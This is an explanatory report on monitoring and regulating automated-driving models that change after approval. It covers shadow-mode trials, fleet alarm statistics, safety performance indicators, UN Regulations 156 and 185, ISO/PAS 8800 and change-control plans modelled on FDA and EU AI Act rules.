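In trial operation, often called shadow mode, a new version receives the car's sensor data and makes its own decisions while the approved version drives. The developer compares the two versions' decisions before anyone depends on the new one. If each car in a fleet of 10,000 meets one pedestrian a day in low sun, one day's trial would supply 10,000 such cases, far more than most stored test sets contain.

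The trial covers only the conditions that occur while it runs. Waymo's August 2025 release, whose cars drove past school buses, could have looked harmless in a July trial because few school buses were on the road. A trial also cannot show how the new version's driving would turn out, because the approved version controls the car. If the new version would have pulled away from a stopped bus while the approved version stayed put, the developer can see that the two disagreed but not what would have happened next.

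The car would have to hold back an on-device update until it had tried the new parameters in enough conditions. If it encountered one pedestrian in low sun a day, collecting 100 such encounters would take more than three months. By then the weather that prompted the adaptation would probably have passed, removing the main reason to adapt in the car.

A developer can send a central release to a small part of the fleet first. Suppose a serious event happens once per 100,000 km, a faulty release doubles that rate, and each car drives 200 km a day. Over 50 days, the fault causes 1,000 extra events if all 10,000 cars receive the release, but ten if only 100 do. However, the other 9,900 cars wait 50 days for the update, which is hard to justify if it repairs a known danger. The developer can restrict the function while they wait, as Waymo did with freeways.

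Rollback restores the previous version of the model. It needs a stored copy, a rule for when to use it, and evidence that the old model still works with the rest of the software. It does not help until another safeguard has detected a problem. Restoring the approved parameters brings the car back within its validated envelope only if it is still driving in conditions that the developer tested. If the car had adapted to a new kind of road surface, the old version might be more dangerous.

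### How much driving a fleet alarm needs

Monitors can also count events on the road, such as emergency braking for a pedestrian whom the car detected too late. At one event per 100,000 km, a fleet that covers a million kilometres can expect ten. Under the Poisson distribution used for the motorway chauffeur's test, the probability of exactly k events when m are expected is:

P(k) = e^(−m) × mᵏ / k!

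The developer has to choose a number that triggers an alarm. Adding up the probabilities of 16 or more events gives:

| What has happened to the rate | Expected events in a million km | Chance of 16 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 4.9% |
| It has risen by half | 15 | 43% |
| It has doubled | 20 | 84% |
| It has doubled in one car out of 100 | 10.1 | 5.2% |

An alarm at 16 events therefore catches a doubled rate most of the time, but misses a 50% rise more often than not. A hundred cars driving 200 km a day each cover a million kilometres in 50 days. If the developer repeats the count every 50 days, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 30%, so someone has to investigate an alarm before withdrawing a version.

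These figures assume that all 100 cars run the same model. If each car has adapted separately, the pooled data can still support a claim about the adaptation procedure, but not a claim that any particular car is safe. For example, the data could show that cars using the procedure have no more events overall than cars with frozen models. One car would need 5,000 days, or almost 14 years, to cover a million kilometres, and its model would have changed many times by then.

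The developer could instead look for cars with several events each. An ordinary car would average 0.1 events in 50 days, and the chance that at least one of the 100 cars has three or more is only about 1.5%. Three events in one car would therefore justify an inspection. But a car whose rate had risen tenfold would still average only one event in that time, and would have an 8% chance of reaching three.

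The fleet alarm would not catch the low-sun detector even if every car had the same fault. If each miss is equally likely to cause an event, the expected number of events falls from 10 to 8.4, so an alarm becomes less likely. The developer has to count low-sun events separately. These would rise from 0.1 to 1 per million kilometres, so the fleet needs to drive about ten million kilometres. Over that distance, the expected number of low-sun events is normally one and would be ten after the change. An alarm at four events would then have a 2% chance of being triggered falsely and would almost certainly catch the fault. A hundred cars would need 500 days to drive that far, and 10,000 cars would need five.

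All these calculations require the distance driven as well as the number of events, and outsiders often don't know the distance. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo point out that public crash reports on automated vehicles in the United States do not include the miles travelled. For the detector, the calculations would also require the distance driven in low sun.

### Safety performance indicators and UL 4600

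Rare events take a long time to accumulate, so developers also measure more frequent ones. Lagging indicators count outcomes such as crashes and injuries, while leading indicators count precursors such as near misses. If a precursor occurs once per 1,000 km, a car driving 200 km a day can expect ten in 50 days, so developers can monitor cars individually. However, a rise in the precursor is a useful warning only if crashes also become more likely. The British transport research company TRL considers a single measure based on crash statistics insufficient and recommends combining leading and lagging indicators (*In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*).

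A safety performance indicator, or SPI, links such a measurement to a claim in the safety case. SPIs are central to UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, first published by Underwriters Laboratories in 2020. UL 4600 requires a developer to argue that the product is safe enough, support the argument with evidence, and keep checking that the claims hold while the product is in service. It doesn't prescribe a particular road test or pass mark. If an SPI crosses its threshold, the claim linked to it may be false, and the developer must investigate even if nobody has been hurt.

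For the pedestrian detector, the SPIs might be:

| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds pedestrians in low sun as well as the approved version did | Low-sun pedestrians whom only the frozen copy detects | 3 in any 100 |
| Every car runs an approved model | Cars whose fingerprint matches no approved version | 1 |

The average detection rate would be a poor SPI here because its rise from 98% to 98.3% is consistent with both claims. The fingerprint indicator needs only one observation from one car. It suits a frozen fleet but would be useless if every car adapted, because every car would cross the threshold.

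In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on two possible leading indicators, distance headway and time to collision, to the UN group that drafted Regulation 185. Distance headway is the gap to the vehicle ahead. Time to collision is that gap divided by the closing speed, so a car 30 metres behind another and approaching it at 10 metres per second has three seconds. The data came from SHRP2, a US study that recorded volunteers driving their own cars, and included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that, in telling crashes from normal driving, headway had an "area under the curve" of 0.883 and time to collision 0.832. This measure is the probability that the indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, so random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect indicator 1.

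Both scores are good, but they don't measure how many warnings would be correct. If headway follows bell curves of equal width in the two groups, a score of 0.883 corresponds to a threshold that catches 80% of crashes and flags 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 contains a crash, that threshold would produce about 25,000 false flags for every crash it caught. False flags matter less if the developer only compares how often two software versions cross the threshold.

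The results also do not establish that the indicators work for automated vehicles. People drove the vehicles in SHRP2, and an automated vehicle may keep perfect distances and still crash for reasons a person would not. Distinguishing a crash from normal driving is also easier than predicting next year's crash rate from this year's headways, especially if the measurements come from just before impact, when the gap is necessarily short. Nobody tested whether either indicator responds when a model changes. They probably would not respond to a change in the low-sun detector, because both measure the gap to another vehicle and the detector has trouble with pedestrians. The Commission plans to analyse more datasets and collect data in the field.

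### What developers monitor in practice

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 formal publications and 36 less formal ones, such as blogs and white papers. It covers machine learning in general, and vehicles are a small part of that. Model performance and drift receive the most attention and have the most mature tools. Automated monitoring that users can adapt is scarce, and research often overlooks the difficulties practitioners face.

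Companies often don't know the right answers while a system is running, so they monitor substitutes. They watch for data drift, a change in the inputs, or for a change in the mix of the model's predictions, which Naveed and colleagues call label drift. Only label drift could reveal the changed pedestrian detector, and only if someone divides the predictions by condition. Among a million pedestrians, total detections rise by 0.3%, from 980,000 to 983,150, which no one would notice. In low sun, detections fall by 18%, from 9,800 to 8,000. The developer would still have to check that the drop wasn't caused by fewer people walking on those days.

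In *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), BMW describes the safety work behind its Level 3 system, Personal Pilot L3. The company monitors its customers' cars for departures from expected behaviour. A dedicated team works around the clock to analyse every minimal-risk manoeuvre, in which a car brings itself to a safer state because it cannot continue. BMW reports that all the parameters it monitors are within expected norms.

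Examining every manoeuvre reveals far more about each event than a count would. But a car begins such a manoeuvre only when it detects a problem. A detector that confidently misses a pedestrian will not trigger one, so the number of manoeuvres could stay within the norm, or even fall, while the car became more dangerous.

### In-service monitoring under Regulation 185

UN Regulation 185, which has yet to enter into force, will make monitoring after sale a legal duty. According to UN News, manufacturers will have to continuously monitor and report on how their automated driving systems perform, so that others can assess the vehicles' performance on real roads. Auditors will also check the manufacturer's safety management system, which must cover the product's whole life.

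Much of the reporting concerns defined occurrences. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes draft guidance from May 2026 with templates for short-term and periodic reports and thresholds for "critical occurrences". One threshold uses delta-V, the sudden change in a vehicle's speed during a collision. Failure to reach a safe state, or mitigated risk condition, is also reportable. SAE International, in a proposal included in *ADS*, interprets this to mean that if the car does reach that state, the manufacturer need not report under this heading that it stopped in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way.

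The definitions and templates still need work. In October 2026, Britain listed flaws including a logically inconsistent definition of "critical occurrence", missing template rows and undefined units, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Inconsistent units or categories would make it harder for an authority to compare reports from different manufacturers, or from one manufacturer before and after an update.

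Suppose the low-sun detector is in one privately owned car among 10,000, and on a winter morning it misses a pedestrian, who jumps out of the way. There is no collision to produce a delta-V, and the car doesn't try to stop, so it has no failed stop to report. The periodic report would hardly change, since one car contributes a ten-thousandth of the fleet's driving. Event reports are therefore unlikely to expose the change before a crash. Even after a crash, the manufacturer would have to suspect the car's own parameters before it could find the change.

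The regulation could work better than this if the manufacturer chose the right indicators. It also imposes a broader duty to monitor performance, and the safety case can include SPIs for fingerprints or for disagreements with a frozen copy. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a suitable aim for in-service monitoring, which is to give an early indication when a system's responses deviate from those expected of the system that passed the assessment, including after an over-the-air update. An authority could ask each manufacturer to show that its indicators would detect such a deviation in a single car as well as in the fleet average.

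This kind of monitoring is rarely used in practice. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (April 2026) called the safety assessment of automated vehicles in use "conceptual, not yet operational". The EU-funded project CERTAIN is developing a monitoring and reporting system because periodic vehicle inspections were not designed for complex driving software. An inspection would still be a convenient time to read a car's fingerprint and run the stored test set on its current model.

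The European Commission has proposed amendments for the next phase of the regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. They would define occurrences by measurable criteria, add leading SPIs, and require an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. They would also explicitly link findings from the road to corrective action and a review of the approval. Of these changes, the leading SPIs would help most with the low-sun detector, provided manufacturers report them by condition. The recovery plan would suit a faulty central release, such as Waymo's in August 2025, but a single car that had learned to overlook people in low sun would not trigger it.

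## What the rules say when a model changes after approval

In countries with type approval, a changed model also raises the legal question of whether the car is still the one the authority approved. *UN Regulation No 156* (UNECE, 2021), which entered into force on 22 January 2021, governs this for software. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, explains that the regulation is meant to keep a vehicle's software compliant with the type approval, including when the manufacturer adds functions to cars already on the road.

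### How Regulation 156 works

The regulation sets rules for the manufacturer's organisation and for each update. The steps are:

1. The manufacturer sets up a software update management system, which is a set of documented procedures for preparing, checking and delivering updates. An authority audits it and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years.
2. The manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions relevant to each approval, with checksums or similar data that reveal any alteration.
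3. Before an update, the manufacturer identifies the cars that will receive it and the other systems in those cars that depend on the changed software.
4. It then assesses whether the update affects an approval. It has to consider whether the update alters a value on which the approval rests, adds or enables a function that was absent at approval, or affects anything the car needs to operate safely.
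5. If the approval is affected, the manufacturer goes to the authority, which may extend the approval or require a new one.
6. The manufacturer delivers the update with protection against tampering. If an over-the-air installation fails, the car must return to its previous version or enter a safe state.

The software identification number, or RXSWIN, links a car's software to its approval records. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation, so steering software covered by Regulation 79 has an R79SWIN. UL's *Software update management systems according to UNECE R156* explains that an inspector can read the number from the vehicle and determine the approval status of the function and its control units.

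The manufacturer has to change the number only when a software change leads to an extension or a new approval. Two cars can therefore show the same number but run different software versions, and they can be told apart only by checking the register. Negotiators are still discussing how widely to use the number. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) includes an interpretation of the regulation's newer version under which a manufacturer that updates registered cars needs a number for every approval it assesses in the process, unless it plans no updates for that system. The same source reports that OICA, the international association of carmakers, doubted in February 2026 that writing the number into each UN regulation would add much.

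The manufacturer itself makes the assessment in step 4. The authority has audited the procedure but does not examine every update the manufacturer judges harmless.

### A retrained model sent to the whole fleet

Suppose a carmaker has sold the motorway chauffeur in Europe with approval under Regulation 157, and now wants to send out an update that raises the top speed from 110 to 130 km/h. The update changes a value in the approval, so the carmaker has to take it to the approval authority.

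The other update contains a lane-detection network retrained to read worn markings. The top speed, the takeover request and the list of functions stay the same, but the network now processes every image differently. The carmaker can't tell from the documentation whether this affects the approval, so it has to test the update. Regulation 156 requires an assessment but does not prescribe how many images of worn markings or low sun to include. A carmaker that compared only average accuracy could record in good faith that the update had no adverse effect, even if lane detection had become much worse in one rare condition.

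*Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles*, a June 2024 guidance text from UNECE's World Forum, recommends that AI updates should not "significantly modify certified functions without resuming certification". Applying "significantly" to a case like the low-sun detector, whose average performance improved, requires a threshold for each condition.

### An update with no release

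The same procedure is difficult to apply to a car that adjusts its own model. Regulation 156 defines a software update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, including a change of configuration parameters. An on-device update changes parameters, but there is no package, and nobody assigns a version or decides which cars should receive it, so there is no natural point at which to carry out step 4.

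On a narrow reading, on-device learning is not a software update. That would not make it lawful, because the car would still contain approval-relevant software that differs from what the authority approved, and the software's checksum would match no entry in the register. A manufacturer could avoid the mismatch by classing the learned parameters as data and excluding them from the checksum, but then the register would no longer describe what determines how the car drives.

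On a broad reading of the rules, every change counts as a new version. If 10,000 cars each update their own model weekly, the manufacturer would have to assess 520,000 versions a year, compared with 12 if it released updates centrally each month.

A third possibility is to approve the learning procedure as part of the vehicle, with limits on what it may change. The authority would then need evidence about every model the procedure could produce within those limits. Engineers can supply that evidence for a camera's mounting angle, but not for thousands of network parameters that change together.

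### The UN debate on learning in the field

According to GlobalAutoRegs, one expert identified continuous learning in an individual vehicle, as opposed to a whole fleet, as an open regulatory issue before the May 2021 session of the UN working party on automated vehicles.

The industry responded over the next two years. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records that the motoring federation FIA preferred narrow AI and supervised learning, and called this a conservative position. OICA's expert agreed with FIA on online learning and supported requiring approval under Regulation 156 before a new version of approval-relevant AI software is deployed. *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* followed in May 2023, from OICA and CLEPA, which represents European parts suppliers. When presenting it, OICA's expert said the existing UN regulations still worked for machine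 learning "as currently used in vehicles". Japan's expert raised possible concerns about the technology after deployment.

The most explicit statement is in a late 2026 document on AI in automotive safety systems, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises without giving a title or author. According to the summary, learning in regulated safety systems "does not occur as incremental training in the field". Retraining produces a new system version, which the manufacturer has to verify, validate and have assessed again before deploying it under Regulation 156.

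The industry associations OICA and CLEPA probably wrote the unsigned text. A UN group on AI is drafting a reference document, and its drafting instructions (also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs) put the two associations in charge of the part on uses and benefits. The unsigned text covers the same subjects, and its position matches what OICA supported in 2022.

The statement describes what manufacturers do and does not forbid anything. A manufacturer that introduced on-device learning in a braking system would make the statement inaccurate, but contradicting it would not break a rule. The reference document will not be binding either. The group plans to submit it to the World Forum in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An April 2026 draft acknowledged that current rules may need to be evaluated for testing and updating AI (GlobalAutoRegs), which is more cautious than the industry's view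 in 2023. Canada has since asked for the draft to cover regression and catastrophic forgetting (GlobalAutoRegs).

In December 2025, while Global Technical Regulation 26 was being drafted, CLEPA and OICA submitted a "clarification of statement on use of artificial intelligence", which GlobalAutoRegs links to the draft. The World Forum adopted the regulation in June 2026, but GlobalAutoRegs lists "software parameter adaptation" and "system updates and thresholds" as work for the next phase. That work could produce the first UN provisions written for a car that adjusts its own model.

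### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

Manufacturers can find more detailed guidance in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800. It covers the AI inside a vehicle function, including training data, testing and measures during operation. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, ISO/PAS 8800 focuses on machine learning but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. It describes properties that a developer can use to argue that a system poses no unreasonable risk.

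The most important provision of ISO/PAS 8800 for a model that changes after deployment requires a new approval before a modified AI system returns to operation. This suits central retraining, where the old version keeps driving while engineers test the new one. A model that learns while driving is never out of operation, so there is no point at which anyone could approve it. The car could comply only by storing its proposed changes until someone approved them, which would in effect be a release. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore offers little support for a car that puts each change into use immediately, whether or not the document's scope formally includes learning in operation.

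### The Dutch proposal for an AI management system

If every retraining needs a new approval, manufacturers may retrain less often, and useful fixes may arrive late. In October 2026, the Netherlands presented the UN group on AI with an alternative. GlobalAutoRegs describes it as an AI management system, an organisational layer that would complement the existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would cover the data, model development, verification and validation, change control and monitoring in operation. One stated advantage is that authorities would not have to devise AI tests for each product or issue a new approval for each model update.

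There is a good case for auditing the manufacturer's development process. An authority that repeats a few track tests after an update is unlikely to discover that detection has worsened in low sun, whereas an auditor can ask whether the manufacturer tests each condition separately and who can stop a release. However, the March 2025 proposal to set up the AI group noted that authorities "lack a frame of reference for auditing such development processes" (GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*). The Netherlands had already pointed to the UN regulations on cybersecurity and software updates as useful precedents, according to GlobalAutoRegs. *Towards AI-Driven Automated Driving Systems*, a 2026 paper on type approval, supports the broader complaint by describing static approval as increasingly inadequate for systems that learn and adapt.

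However, a certificate for an organisation is weak evidence about a particular model. Waymo formally reviews its releases, but its August 2025 software still made cars drive past stopped school buses. Procedures can also deteriorate between audits. The United Kingdom asked the AI group to list such risks, including ineffective change management and too little independence between a model's developers and its verifiers (GlobalAutoRegs).

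The administrative saving is uncertain too. Several delegations in the working party opposed automatic mutual recognition of management-system certificates (GlobalAutoRegs). In September 2026, industry associations warned that a proposed change to the rules on these certificates would lead to the same system being approved two or three times (GlobalAutoRegs). A fourth management system could add to that burden.

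An AI management system would usefully supplement vehicle approval, but it should not by itself entitle a manufacturer to change a pedestrian detector without limit. The authority could keep control without examining every update if it agreed in advance which changes are allowed and which tests they must pass. Medical-device law in the United States already allows this.

### Two ways to agree on changes in advance

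The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. Congress gave it this power in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The plan describes the intended modifications, sets out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The protocol covers data, retraining, performance tests with their acceptance criteria, and how updates reach users.

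For example, a company that sells software for finding lung nodules in scans might expect hospitals to buy new scanners. Its plan could allow retraining on images from those scanners, provided that the new version finds at least as many nodules as the authorised one on a separate test set. If it does, the company can release it without another application. If it doesn't, or if the company wants the software to detect fractures as well, the plan does not cover the change. The FDA's guidance allows automatic updates and changes that differ between sites, but the FDA expects the company to specify them and explain how it will validate them.

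Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk AI system. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if they were "pre-determined by the provider" at the first assessment and are described in the technical documentation. The documentation must also describe the technical means of keeping the system compliant.

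Both rules let a system change without a new application, but they differ in what the developer must settle beforehand. The FDA's plan contains a test protocol that the agency has reviewed. The Act requires the developer to determine the changes and the resulting performance in advance, but leaves the testing method to the documentation and to standards. A developer who writes only that "the model will adapt to local conditions" has not usefully determined its performance. If applied strictly, the article therefore permits narrow, well-understood learning and excludes the open-ended learning that caused forgetting in the adaptation experiments.

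Article 43 does not apply directly to type-approved cars. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, explains that the Act applies to AI systems within vehicle type approval only indirectly, through sector rules that did not yet exist in February 2026. When the European Commission writes those rules, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 15. This duty does not cover Article 43. Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning to limit the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. EU vehicle law could therefore adopt this requirement without adopting Article 43's permission for planned changes.

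US law has no comparable step, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles. They can change a driving model without asking NHTSA as long as the vehicles still meet the federal safety standards. The agency acts mainly after the fact, through investigations and recalls. States may also require permits, as California does for driverless cars. NHTSA is revising its voluntary guidance on automated driving, and "post-deployment enhancement" is among the possible topics. The comment period runs until July 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs).

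### What a change plan for a car would have to contain

A carmaker could not simply copy a plan from a medical device. Radiologists can mark the nodules in a new set of scans, and later diagnoses can confirm many of their answers. A car that drives past an undetected pedestrian usually learns nothing from it. The plan would therefore have to rely on images that people have already labelled and on comparisons with the approved model. For the pedestrian detector, it might contain the following:

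| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retraining of the detector with new winter images; no change to the planner, the sensors or the ODD |
| Fixed reference | The version that the authority approved, even after several updates |
| Test by condition | At least 100 pedestrians in each of 50 conditions, with no more than eight misses in any of them |
| Test of the whole car | Simulated and track scenarios that include low sun, children and stopped school buses |
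| Release | Trial operation without control, then 100 cars, then the fleet |
| Reasons to withdraw | Lost detections in low sun above a set rate, or any car with an unknown fingerprint |
| End of the permission | A new sensor, a new type of road, or a failed test that the carmaker cannot explain |

The whole car needs to be tested because improving one component can disrupt another, as happened in Waymo's August release. The plan should also state how common each condition is expected to be, because the tests measure only how well the car handles it.

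The number of attempts needs a limit as well. Take a stricter low-sun test that allows five misses in 100. A detector that misses 10% of pedestrians in low sun, five times the approved rate, has about a 6% chance of passing by luck. If the carmaker tries 20 different versions, all equally bad, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.942²⁰ ≈ 70%

Versions trained in similar ways tend to fail on the same images, so the real figure would probably be lower. Even so, a carmaker that kept retraining until a version passed would be selecting partly for luck. It could prevent this by holding back a second set of images for a single final test.

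This problem is much worse for on-device updates, because each car would make its own attempts, perhaps every week, against the same stored images. A single car also cannot run the track tests or release a change in stages. An authority could reasonably begin with plans for central retraining and limit on-device changes to tested forms of adaptation that the car discards at the end of each trip.

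Inspectors would need a way to check that cars stay within such a plan. CITA, the international association of vehicle inspection bodies, has proposed standardised access to software versions, event logs and the safety status of AI systems throughout a vehicle's life, according to GlobalAutoRegs. With that access, an inspector could compare the fingerprint of the AI model in a car with those of the versions released under the plan, which the RXSWIN alone would not allow.
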